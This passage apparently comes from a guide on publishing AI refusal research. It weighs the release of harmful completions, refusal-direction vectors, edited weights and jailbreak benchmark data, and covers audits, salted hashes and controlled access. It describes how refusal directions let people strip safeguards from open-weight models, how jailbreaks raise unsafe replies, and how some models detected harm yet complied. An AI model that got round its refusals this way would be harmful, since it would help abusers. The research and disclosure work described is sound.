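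Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, which adds a second text to check. The reasoning may discuss a dangerous subject at length before the model decides to refuse. Removing it is cautious but can make the refusals less useful for training, as Lee and colleagues found. They averaged three rates of harmful replies and one rate of needless refusals, so a lower score is better. When they removed the reasoning from the training refusals, this average rose from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The smallest Qwen model, however, became slightly safer without the reasoning (29.6% to 27.0%), although it got worse at mathematics and science problems. A team that publishes reasoning should screen it separately, because a harmless refusal can follow reasoning that contains dangerous details.

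### Safe completions and mixed answers

OpenAI's paper on safe completions, by Yuan and colleagues, describes a kind of training that makes the usual rule harder to apply. Safe-completion training rewards the model for the quality of the reply itself. Each reply gets a score for helpfulness, $h$, and one for safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A detailed harmful completion gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score is zero. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help. Safe completions and refusals that offer a useful alternative can score well on both safety and helpfulness. Models trained this way therefore give fewer flat refusals to borderline requests and more replies with some real content.

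If a team counts safe completions as non-compliance, as Li and colleagues would, it will publish them along with the refusals under the usual rule. That will often be fine, but a developer's safety standard applies to one reply to one user. A study that samples the same prompt five times may collect five safe completions that each leave out a different detail, and a reader who has all five can combine them to fill in the gaps.

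Mixed answers carry the opposite risk, because they look like refusals but contain the harmful material. Lyu and colleagues counted them as failures. They also report a stricter rule that counts only unqualified completions, which lowers Claude's failure rate from 3.4% to 0.7%. Both rules are defensible for measuring a model, but a team that used the stricter one to decide what to publish would release 43 texts that an abuser could use, each with a disclaimer attached. The usable part typically came at the end, so a screener who read only the first lines would have missed it.

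The decision to publish a reply should depend on its content rather than its label. The team can test whether the reply would give an attacker who already has the prompt anything more, such as a step, a correction, a missing detail, or ready-to-use text. If not, the team can treat the reply as a refusal. Otherwise, the team should treat it as a harmful completion and estimate the marginal risk, which may still be close to zero if the added information is already in standard textbooks. This test takes more work than sorting by label because someone has to read the replies.

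### The case for releasing harmful completions

Withholding harmful completions makes it harder to build safety filters, which learn to recognize harmful replies from collected examples. Lee and colleagues needed one such filter, Llama Guard 3, to clean their training data, and they tried a second, WildGuard, to see whether the choice mattered. Lyu and colleagues trained their own classifier, which labeled about 85% of their 9,600 outputs. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.86 for mixed answers, and nobody outside the team can try to improve on those scores without the replies.

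Research on severity also needs the text of the replies, because a rate of harmful replies counts a vague paragraph the same as a working plan. Yuan and colleagues report that the remaining failures after safe-completion training are less severe than those of models trained to refuse. This claim is important because widely deployed models use the method, but outsiders can't test the claim from labels.

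Several teams have found these reasons strong enough to release harmful replies. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 transcripts of people trying to get harmful replies from its models (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*), and warned other developers not to train chat models on them. In 2023, Ji and colleagues released *BeaverTails*, a set of more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, over half of which its labelers judged unsafe, under a license that ruled out commercial use. WildGuardMix, the 2024 collection used to build the WildGuard filter, has about 92,000 labeled examples, and its publisher required people to accept conditions before downloading it. These were the terms at release, and hosts and authors can change them, so a team that wants to reuse a collection or cite it as a precedent should check its current page.

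These releases are weaker precedents than they look. Most of the BeaverTails answers came from a small model from early 2023, which could seldom give accurate help with a difficult task. A current model may be able to, so releasing its replies openly carries more risk. An open release is also permanent, whereas the publisher of a gated collection can at least stop new downloads if a problem is found, although people can still get access by lying on the request form.

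The case for releasing the invented study's completions is weaker than the case for releasing those collections. Sixty completions are far too few to train a filter. A developer who wants more can download model B and generate them, as can an attacker, so B's availability reduces both the benefit and the risk of publishing its completions. But nobody can regenerate the particular 60 behind the published labels. Checking those labels is the best reason to show the completions to anyone, but it requires only a few trusted readers. Open release makes more sense for mild material, such as insults or well-known scams, where the text adds little to what people can already find and researchers want to study how judges handle it.

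### Sorting the 4,000 replies

| Replies | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,900 | Publish after screening |
| Mixed answers | 40 | Read all of them, publish those that add nothing to the prompt, withhold the rest |
| Harmful completions | 60 | Withhold the text, publish the labels and a summary of severity |

The refusals need screening because some may not be refusals. Lee and colleagues told every model to refuse, but the filter still flagged 12.86% of the smallest DeepSeek model's replies to harmful prompts, compared with 0.16% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Not every flagged reply is harmful, since the filter also flagged 11.01% of the DeepSeek model's replies to benign prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also miss some unsafe replies. Replacing it with WildGuard produced models that were about equally safe, which is reassuring about the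 training method but doesn't show how many harmful replies are in the released data.

A team might decide to read a random sample. Suppose it reads 200 of the 3,900 refusals and finds nothing harmful. If a share $p$ of the refusals were mislabeled, the chance of drawing 200 clean ones would be about $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.0149$$

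The upper bound is about 1.5%, or about 58 of the 3,900 replies. (An exact calculation that accounts for the finite number of replies gives 56.) The true number could easily be zero, but after reading 200 refusals and finding none harmful, the team still can't rule out publishing nearly as many harmful replies as it decided to withhold. The calculation assumes that the readers notice every harmful reply. If they notice only four out of five, the bound rises to about 72.

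Ruling out a small number of mislabeled replies takes a much larger sample. The team would have to read about 1,000 replies to rule out ten or more mislabeled ones with the same confidence, and 3,705 of the 3,900 to rule out even one, so it may as well read them all. That is realistic for a collection of this size because most refusals are short. Two people splitting the replies and each reading four a minute would finish in about eight hours.

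If the collection is too large for that, the team should concentrate on the refusals most likely to be mislabeled. These include Model B's refusals of prompts that it answered on another try. There are at most 400 of them, since B's 100 replies that weren't refusals came from at most 100 prompts, and each prompt was tried five times, leaving at most four refusals per prompt. The team should also check unusually long refusals and any that contain lists or code. It can run a second filter over the rest, then check a random sample to estimate what the filter missed. For the few subjects where one leaked reply could do serious harm, the team should read every refusal to the end, including any reasoning, or leave those refusals out.

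## Deciding on findings about the model's internals

A paper about a model's internals can be dual use even if it contains no harmful completions. A developer who knows where refusals arise in a model can check whether safety training worked and repair it where it failed. Someone who has downloaded the model can use the same knowledge to stop it from refusing. Screening the completions does not reduce this risk, because it comes from the finding and its supporting files.

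*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of repair. The team studied reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests, using a detector that estimates from a model's activations how likely it is to refuse. In many of these models, the estimate was high during the reasoning and fell sharply just before the reply, so the models had apparently detected the harm and answered anyway. The team then retrained on only the examples with the largest falls. These made up 1.7% of the safety data, and retraining on them improved safety about as much as using the full set.

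### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction in the activations, and that someone with the weights could use it to make a model refuse less or more. The researchers acknowledged that their method made it somewhat easier to jailbreak open-weight models. But people could already do so by training a model further, so the researchers did not think publishing would substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They also argued that policymakers and researchers need evidence of how fragile current safeguards are.

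Other people did use the finding to build attacks that strip refusals from safety-trained models, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) note in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Joad and colleagues tested whether a single direction accounts for all refusals by comparing 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

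Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The team used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unaltered model handled half of each kind correctly. When they pushed a Gemma model toward refusal, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50%. The direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal, such as whether it cited the law or said it was only a program.

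Son and colleagues, who used matched prompts to compare safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge, found differences between the two as well as the shared direction. A classifier trained on activations from safety refusals could separate knowledge refusals from ordinary answers with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals was 58% to 63% accurate on the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%. The features specific to each kind of refusal became pronounced only in the last layers. The researchers conclude that the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it.

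These results are useful to developers, who might be able to reduce one kind of needless refusal without weakening another kind. They are less reassuring about misuse, because both studies found that the different kinds share a large component, and an attacker doesn't care why a model refuses. Weakening this component might also make a model less willing to admit ignorance, and so more likely to invent an answer, which would make it less useful to an attacker. But Joad and colleagues found that when they suppressed safety refusals, a third to a half of the refusals on other grounds remained. A team therefore shouldn't count on this side effect when it estimates risk.

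The study by Joad and colleagues also suggests that knowing a refusal direction may help people remove refusals more directly than it helps them repair refusals, a difference that authors rarely mention. Pushing a model along the direction makes it refuse nearly everything, while a defender needs it to refuse only the right requests. Such a crude control is good enough for a misuser, who wants fewer refusals across the board. The direction may become more useful for repair if somebody builds a more selective tool from it, as Yin and colleagues did.

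### Six artifacts in rising order of concern

The order below is based on how much work an artifact saves a misuser with little skill, assuming that the general idea of a refusal direction is already public.

| Artifact | What a replicator needs it for | What a misuser gains | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described finding | To know the claim, the models and the size of the effect | The knowledge that something is possible | Publish |
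| Plots | To compare the pattern with their own results | A rough idea of where in the model to look | Publish, with less detail if needed |
| Detector that reads activations | To score new prompts in the same way | Fast feedback on whether a request will lead to a refusal | Publish its scores, review the detector itself |
| Analysis code | To settle choices that the paper leaves unclear | A tool that may work on many models | Publish the measurement code, hold back code that weakens refusals |
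| Vectors | To check their own calculation directly | A shortcut for one particular model | Publish comparisons between vectors |
| Edited weights | To repeat tests without redoing the edit | A finished model that takes no skill to use | Withhold if the edit weakens refusals |

Describing a finding is normally safe because turning the description into a working method takes skill, but a discovery that nobody else has made is an exception. In 2024, the existence of a single direction that controls refusal was what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a general idea that creates risk even without the details. Capable readers could do a lot with one sentence stating it. A team with a comparably new result should consider the risk of publishing the abstract before the risk of releasing the files. If a team has only confirmed a known result on one more model, describing it adds almost nothing to what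 readers can already do.

A plot can help someone who wants to disable refusal narrow down which parts of a model to target. Yin and colleagues print a heat map of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It marks the heads that work against refusal, and switching off a small share of them made the models safer. But it also marks the heads that support refusal. Other scientists need to see whether the effect is concentrated or spread out, and a chart of how many heads have an effect of a given size would show that without identifying any of them. If the model is old or the pattern takes minutes to reproduce, removing the detail makes the paper worse with no safety benefit.

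A detector can be more sensitive than its protective purpose suggests. The one that Yin and colleagues trained calculates

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one position in the text, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Training such a detector means finding $w$, which is itself a direction in the activations. A team that has decided to withhold its vectors but releases a linear detector has therefore published something close to what it meant to withhold. It can publish the detector's scores on each prompt instead, and those are enough to check its reported accuracy.

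The ranking of code below vectors is debatable. A vector fits one version of one model, while code can produce a new vector for a model that doesn't exist yet. A novice would still find it easier to apply a finished vector than to get research code running on a different model, but a skilled misuser would prefer the code. Replicators need the code more than anything else on the list, because the results depend on choices that a paper can easily describe too vaguely to repeat. Releasing the code that measures activations while withholding the code that weakens refusals keeps most of the scientific value, though as with any withheld code, this mainly protects against less skilled people.

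Few people replicating a study need its vectors. Anyone with the prompts, the measurement code and an open-weight model can recompute them, and a table of similarities lets them check the main claim. Joad and colleagues, for example, report the similarity of all 55 pairs of their 11 directions, so readers can judge whether the directions differ. Because vectors are easy to recompute, withholding them gives little protection. Whether to publish a vector matters little unless it took unusual skill or computing power to find.

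Edited weights are the clearest case for withholding. Suppose the team in the invented study makes a copy of model B that no longer refuses. B refused at least 300 of the 400 prompts all five times. A copy that answers those prompts gives ordinary users what B did not, and they don't need to know anything about activations to use it. A release also can't be undone. Models edited to refuse more reliably, like those repaired by Yin and colleagues, don't raise this problem and can be published like any other model.

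### Four justifications

Many teams argue that their method needs access to the weights, so nobody can use it directly on a hosted model. This limit protects the public only to the extent that open-weight models are too weak to do serious harm. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

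Other estimates vary, but none of them is long compared with the life of a paper:

| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first and last figures come from the list of findings on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable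 open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

Even a lag of eight months or a year would only delay the problem. A paper stays online, and if its method carries over to new models, each stronger open-weight release increases the harm that a reader could do with it, so $h_g$ in the formula for marginal risk rises after publication. The harm possible with open-weight models is already high enough to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. If a method needs the weights, that is a good reason to expect no immediate effect on hosted models, but it doesn't show that the work is harmless.

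A second justification is that **the same result was already obtainable**. Arditi and colleagues relied on it in 2024, and it was partly right, since people could already train refusals out of a model whose weights they had. But their abstract describes the jailbreak as novel, with minimal effect on the model's other capabilities. A new method that largely preserves those capabilities is more useful to someone who wants to misuse the model, even if a clumsier method already existed.

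The argument has become much stronger for work that repeats the basic finding. By August 2026, a news item for general readers, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), mentioned in passing that people can remove the guardrails of open-weight models. A team that uses a two-year-old method on a two-year-old model adds little to what is already public, but it still has to consider whatever is new in its own paper. Joad and colleagues, for instance, also compare how broadly different versions of the intervention suppress refusals, and they can't justify publishing that comparison by pointing to the 2024 paper.

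Some authors say that **the paper explains a mechanism and offers no recipe**. Joad and colleagues admit that others could misuse techniques like theirs, but say they reduce the risk by focusing on "analysis rather than deployment", using established benchmarks and stressing how brittle such control is. These statements describe the authors' purpose, and a reader may have a different one. A paper should count as containing a recipe if a competent programmer could produce a model that doesn't refuse by following the methods section and running the released code.

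This problem is hard to avoid, because the usual way to show that a mechanism causes refusals is to interfere with it and see whether the refusals stop. Sometimes a team can try to induce refusals instead. Son and colleagues pushed their models toward refusing harmless control prompts and measured how much the refusal rate rose. The effect was strong in their Llama model and weaker in Qwen and Gemma. A test like this produces no harmful completions and requires no model with weakened safeguards. It shows that a direction can cause a refusal, but not whether ordinary refusals depend on it. To show that they do, a team may need the riskier experiment, but it can report the size of the effect without releasing the altered model. Son and colleagues concede that insights like theirs could help weaken safeguards, and ask readers to use them responsibly, though this request doesn't restrain anyone.

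Finally, authors claim that **the defensive value is greater**. This is plausible for some papers, but a general hope that understanding leads to safer models would justify publishing anything. The claim is more convincing when authors name a defender, show the defense working and explain why the defender needs the artifact. Yin and colleagues do the first two, with a repair that any developer of a reasoning model could try. They also report that using a language model as judge to choose the training examples gave comparable safety gains, so the detector's advantage is mainly convenience and flexibility.

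The defensive argument supports publishing methods and findings much more strongly than publishing vectors or edited copies, because developers have their own weights and can compute their own vectors. The same is true of the policy argument that Arditi and colleagues make, since a government deciding how to treat open-weight models needs credible evidence that safeguards are easy to remove but doesn't need a model without them.

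### When the readout is sensitive

Most of these papers treat harmful text as dangerous and internal measurements as ordinary data. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, restrict the measurements too. They wanted to know whether two models that refuse equally well can differ internally. Using small Qwen models, they gave one copy safety training alone and trained another on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies then complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

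The team's probe lists the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the activations at one point in a reply most strongly promote. A language model then judged which of these named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The copies that had previously been trained on harmful examples generally yielded slightly more such tokens. Their refusal rate also fell faster at first when the team then trained both copies on harmful examples.

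Yang and colleagues keep the prompts, the full harmful completions and the token lists under controlled access. They publish mainly aggregate results, summaries of the validation and information about where the material came from. They also print short excerpts, which include two of the tokens, "credentials" and "phishing".

The reason to restrict the lists is that they can contain what a refusal leaves out. If a model declines to explain how to make something dangerous while its activations favor the name of a key ingredient, a list of those tokens is part of a harmful completion. For this study the precaution seems stricter than necessary, because the largest model has only 7 billion parameters and the word "phishing" would not help anyone plan a phishing attack. The precaution would make far more sense for a leading model and a question about weapons, where a single technical term could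 save a novice a long search.

The restriction also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. The probe produced four lists for each of 800 prompts, or 64,000 tokens at each layer of each copy. The largest average gap among the three model sizes was 0.106 harmful tokens per list, or about 340 in those 64,000. A gap that small could depend on how the judge handles doubtful words. In a blinded audit of 700 prompt–token pairs, human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms as relevant. The audit didn't test how well the judge decides whether a token names a means of doing harm or only shows that the model recognized a danger. Outsiders can't test this without the lists.

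As with prompts, a team could replace each token with a random code and publish the codes with the judge's labels. Readers could then recompute the gap and see whether a few frequent tokens account for it, although they couldn't check the labels. The team could also publish the actual words for mild subjects, after reading them. The copies trained on harmful examples need stricter handling than either kind of list, because they can write complete answers. Yang and colleagues recommend access controls, logging, rules on how long to keep the files, and institutional review for these copies.

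## Letting others check a study whose outputs are withheld

When a team withholds its harmful completions, readers have to trust its labels because they can't check whether the judge was right to label a reply harmful. Sometimes enough labels are wrong to change a study's conclusion.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), for example, tests whether processing requests in batches ever turns a model's refusal into compliance, or the reverse. Servers usually batch several users' requests together because it is faster. The size of the batch can affect how numbers are rounded inside the model, so a model may answer the same prompt differently even with all deliberate randomness turned off. Kadadekar ran the same prompts under different batch conditions, with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. In three small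 models, an automatic scorer recorded a changed label for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the control questions. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. The others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%.

Someone who had only the scorer's labels could have repeated every calculation and still got 0.51%. The correction is also hard to check, because one person made it and nobody measured how often a second reader would agree. New data can sometimes correct a finding when the old replies are unavailable. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, safety labels were no more likely to change than control labels.

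### From labels to audits

The easiest remedy is to add the model version, the sampling settings and every judge's score to the label file, which has a random code in place of each prompt. Readers can count the rows to see whether any replies are missing, since the invented study must have 4,000. They can also use the rows to check that the totals follow from the labels, but not that the labels are right.

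Readers also need the judge's full instructions and its error rates against human labels. The instructions let them run the same judge on replies they collect themselves. The error rates let them estimate the true share of harmful replies, $p$, from the share that the judge flagged, $q$:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

Here $f$ is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags and $m$ is the share of harmful replies that it misses. Suppose a judge flagged 100 of model B's 2,000 replies, or 5%, as harmful completions or mixed answers. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and misses 10% of harmful ones, the true share is about 4.5%. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the estimate falls to zero, so judge error could account for the whole finding. The error rates must also come from replies like those in the study, because a judge that does well on plain refusals may do badly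 on mixed answers.

Redacted excerpts show what kind of reply received each label. They suit mixed answers, where a reader may want to see how the model declined before it complied. But the team removes the part that made the reply harmful, so readers can't tell from an excerpt whether the instructions were usable. The team also chooses the excerpts, and it can limit the resulting bias by drawing them at random and stating how much text each cut removed. Removing a single word doesn't help if readers can easily guess it from the surrounding sentences.

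A team that withholds completions can publish their hashes with the paper. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single comma gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody can work back from the code to an unknown text or find a second text with the same code. If the team later shows a completion to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and check it against the published one to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

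A plain hash gives the text away if somebody can guess it. Many prompts come from public collections, so a reader could hash every prompt in a collection and look for matches, which would undo the random codes in the label file. The solution is to add a salt, a long random string that the team keeps secret and never reuses:

$$c=H(s\,\|\,x)$$

where $x$ is the text, $s$ is its salt, $\|$ joins the two, $H$ is the hash function and $c$ is the published code. Guessing the text is then useless without the salt. The team gives an auditor the salts for the texts under review, and the other texts stay protected.

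A hash doesn't prove that the label is correct, or even that a model wrote the text. An auditor can check whether the model wrote it by running the prompt again and comparing the results, but this works only if the model gives exactly the same reply every time. Kadadekar's final experiment tested this on 55 cases in which a label had already changed. With standard serving software, the text changed in 25 of them and the label in 22. With a setting that makes the calculation independent of batch size, nothing changed. A mismatch under standard software is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and a team that wants others to reproduce its hashes should use such a setting and report it.

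For this experiment, Kadadekar recommends publishing counts, hashes, scripts and metadata for each condition, and keeping the raw harmful prompts and completions private unless a controlled-access review needs them. This is sensible, although Kadadekar doesn't mention salting the hashes. Readers could confirm how the 22 changes were counted, but not whether the scorer was right about them. An earlier experiment in the same paper found that most apparent changes were scoring errors, so controlled-access review is more important here than the recommendation suggests.

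Controlled access lets vetted researchers read the replies and check the labels for themselves. The team should state who decides on applications, how long a decision takes and whether researchers may copy the files or only view them. Offering access doesn't show that the labels are right, since a team can offer it for years without anyone checking one. People without access still have to rely on what those researchers report.

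An outside audit ensures that the study is checked at least once. The auditor, not the team, should draw the sample. The auditor then checks the hashes, labels the replies without seeing the original labels, reruns some prompts and publishes the number of disagreements. In the invented study, the auditor could read all 100 of B's harmful completions and mixed answers, plus a random sample of the refusals. The audit shows whether an independent reader would assign the same labels, but not whether the instructions in a reply would work. Readers also have to trust the auditor.

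### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that uses several of these remedies. The team tested eight open-weight systems with 264 seed prompts, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, both as written and in versions altered by known jailbreaks. A group of language models judged the replies. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% with the original prompts to 18.65% with the altered ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the team calls the Resilience Gap.

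The first column of figures below is calculated from the published percentages, since 24 prompts sent to eight systems give 192 replies per category.

| Hazard | Unsafe replies to plain prompts (of 192) | Plain prompts | Under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
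| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

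Jailbreaks had the largest effect on the requests that systems normally refuse most reliably. They raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of about 21 points in the three smaller systems and about zero in the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. These systems may have detected the attacks or failed to parse the altered prompts, or the judge may have misclassified their replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. The obvious first step would be to read the replies, but outsiders don't have them.

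The judge's published error rates can't apply to the benchmark's replies as a whole. Measured against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, even if every reply were safe. This judge flagged only 18.65%, and correcting for those errors gives an impossible true share of unsafe replies, about −42%. The error rates come from a separate set of 859 replies, which may have been unusually hard to judge. A table comparing the judge's labels with the human ones, for each kind of reply, would help explain the discrepancy without helping an attacker.

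The human labels are also less reliable than they first appear. Nine people labeled the same 40 replies and agreed well on whether a reply was unsafe (0.88). They agreed less on the two scores used to decide this: whether the reply treated the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and how much it helped someone carry it out (0.63). One person labeled the other 819 replies.

Even the overall rise depends on the judge being equally strict with both kinds of prompt. If it wrongly flagged about eight more of every 100 safe replies under attack, that alone would produce a rise of this size. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not cancel out. It would take a much larger difference in strictness to explain the 21-point gap in the smaller systems.

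### What MLCommons withholds, and who can inspect it

| Material | Published | Kept for authorized review |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's grade and gap, pooled rates by hazard and by broad type of attack | Each system's rates by hazard or type of attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories, how the team chose them | Names, exact prompts, templates, code, settings, which attack went with which seed prompt |
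| Judge | Stages, scoring rules, error rates | Component models, instructions, thresholds |
| Individual replies | None | Prompts, replies, human labels, scores |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attack material: it could help people misuse models, and developers could train on it to raise their scores without making their models more robust. They withhold the judge's instructions mainly for the second reason. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* likewise keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The concern about training no longer applies once an evaluator retires a test, though the risk of misuse may remain. It is also weaker for a study that a team runs only once, because developers gain little by tuning a model to its judge. The team in the invented study should therefore publish its judge's instructions.

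Because a release is permanent, Maple and colleagues weighed the worst realistic harm it could cause, not the typical harm. They considered how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers lack information or materials. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than rates pooled across systems. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish more detail. Child-safety experts told them that results for each system would be valuable to organizations that respond to this abuse.

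The team is withholding each system's results by hazard for now because they are too imprecise. One system answered only 24 plain prompts per hazard, so a single label changes its rate by about four points. A member organization suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and the team agreed. The judge gives only yes-or-no answers, so any margin calculated now would not account for the judge's mistakes.

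Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the full evidence under controlled conditions. The only inspection reported so far is a member organization's review of how the team implemented the attacks. That is weaker than an outside audit, because the reviewer belongs to the consortium and reviewing the attacks doesn't test the labels. The team reports that one of the eight systems had also helped generate the prompts for one attack, a flaw that outsiders could hardly have found. The team calculates that removing this attack would not change the system's grade.

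Before publication, MLCommons sent preliminary results and its proposed disclosure rules to members of its working group and to outside experts. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the child-safety rules. The consortium also discussed disclosure with participants in a forum drafting an international standard. The developers of the eight systems got 14 days' notice, but they could block publication only if a model's license or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This release is more open than version 0.5, for which MLCommons anonymized the results and published no ranking.

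### Three objections to controlled access

**When outputs are "available on request", access depends on an author who may not answer.** Authors change jobs and lose files, and they have little reason to help a critic. A team can reduce this risk by depositing the files with an archive that decides on requests by a fixed date and publishes how many it granted. Maple and colleagues recommend secure repositories and third-party verification for similar reasons. An organization that keeps its own evidence, such as MLCommons, is less likely to lose it than a single author, but it still decides who may check its claims.

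**Vetting favors established institutions.** A reviewer can confirm a professor's identity in minutes, while an unaffiliated researcher may have nobody to vouch for them. Kadadekar, who recommends controlled access, is listed as an independent researcher and might not pass a strict check. It would be fairer to judge applicants on their proposed analysis and the security of the files than on their employer. An archive could also check that an applicant's code doesn't copy out the withheld replies, run it on them, and return only the totals. People who are turned away can generate new replies from open-weight models if they have the prompts. They can't do this for the MLCommons benchmark, because the altered prompts are withheld too.

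Open release avoids both problems and lets critics start work without anyone's permission. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts and judges, and that one of them, JailbreakBench, requires the same of submissions. The argument for restriction is strongest when the material would help an attacker or when a benchmark will be used again. Many one-time studies of mild subjects meet neither condition.

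**The companies consulted may have an interest in the outcome.** The MLCommons paper lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm among its authors. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) also lists Meta and Intel among the companies whose experts worked on the consortium's earlier safety benchmark. Google developed two of the eight systems tested. The benchmark needs these companies' expertise, but some of them could benefit from vague results.

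Several rules limit the companies' influence. The team chose systems mainly by download counts, with at most one per company in each size class, and it withholds detailed results for every system, including those of competitors. The statistical reason for withholding them is also sound. Nothing in the paper suggests that a company changed a result, but readers can't rule it out because they don't know what the companies asked for. MLCommons could publish a list of the comments it received and the changes it made in response.

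Gray Swan has a similar relationship with NVIDIA, which is helping it develop 12 new benchmarks. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. Its tracker ranked an NVIDIA model as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, with a failure rate of 94.3%. Publishing such a bad result about a partner's model is some evidence of independence, and it is stronger than a statement about funding.

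### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with "a high risk for misuse". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and give a short justification. In its guidelines, NeurIPS mentions usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters as possible safeguards, and asks authors to "make a best faith effort".

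The safeguards question covers what a team releases, not how others can check what it withholds, so a team that publishes only summary tables can reasonably answer "not applicable". The checklist's closest guidance, on reproducibility, lets a team limit access to a model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. A good answer on safeguards should meet that standard too.

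A weak answer for the invented study would be:

> Yes. We considered the risks carefully and release our data responsibly. Harmful outputs are available from the authors on reasonable request.

A reviewer can't tell from this which files are public, what the risk is or who decides whether a request is reasonable. A strong answer would be:

> We read all 3,900 refusals and publish them with the prompts, except for requests about mass-casualty weapons. We also publish the sampling code, the judge's instructions and error rates, and a label for each of the 4,000 replies. We withhold the 60 harmful completions and any mixed answers that add usable detail to the prompt, and publish a salted hash of each. A university archive holds these texts and decides on requests for access within 30 days, using public criteria that don't depend on the applicant's employer. An auditor with no ties to either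 model's developer labeled all 100 replies that weren't refusals and a random sample of 200 refusals. The auditor disagreed with seven of our labels, which we list in the appendix.

The strong answer contains specific claims that others can test. A reviewer can open the label file and look for the seven disagreements, and a critic can later apply to the archive and see whether it replies within 30 days.

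## Reporting that an attempt to bypass refusals failed

When a team tries to get past a model's refusals and the refusal rate doesn't measurably change, readers can take the null result to mean that this attempt failed, that this kind of attempt fails, or that the model is safe. Only the first claim follows directly from the data, provided the responses were labeled correctly. To support the second, the team needs results from other versions of the attempt and from other models. No single study can test the third, because it covers everything an attacker might try.

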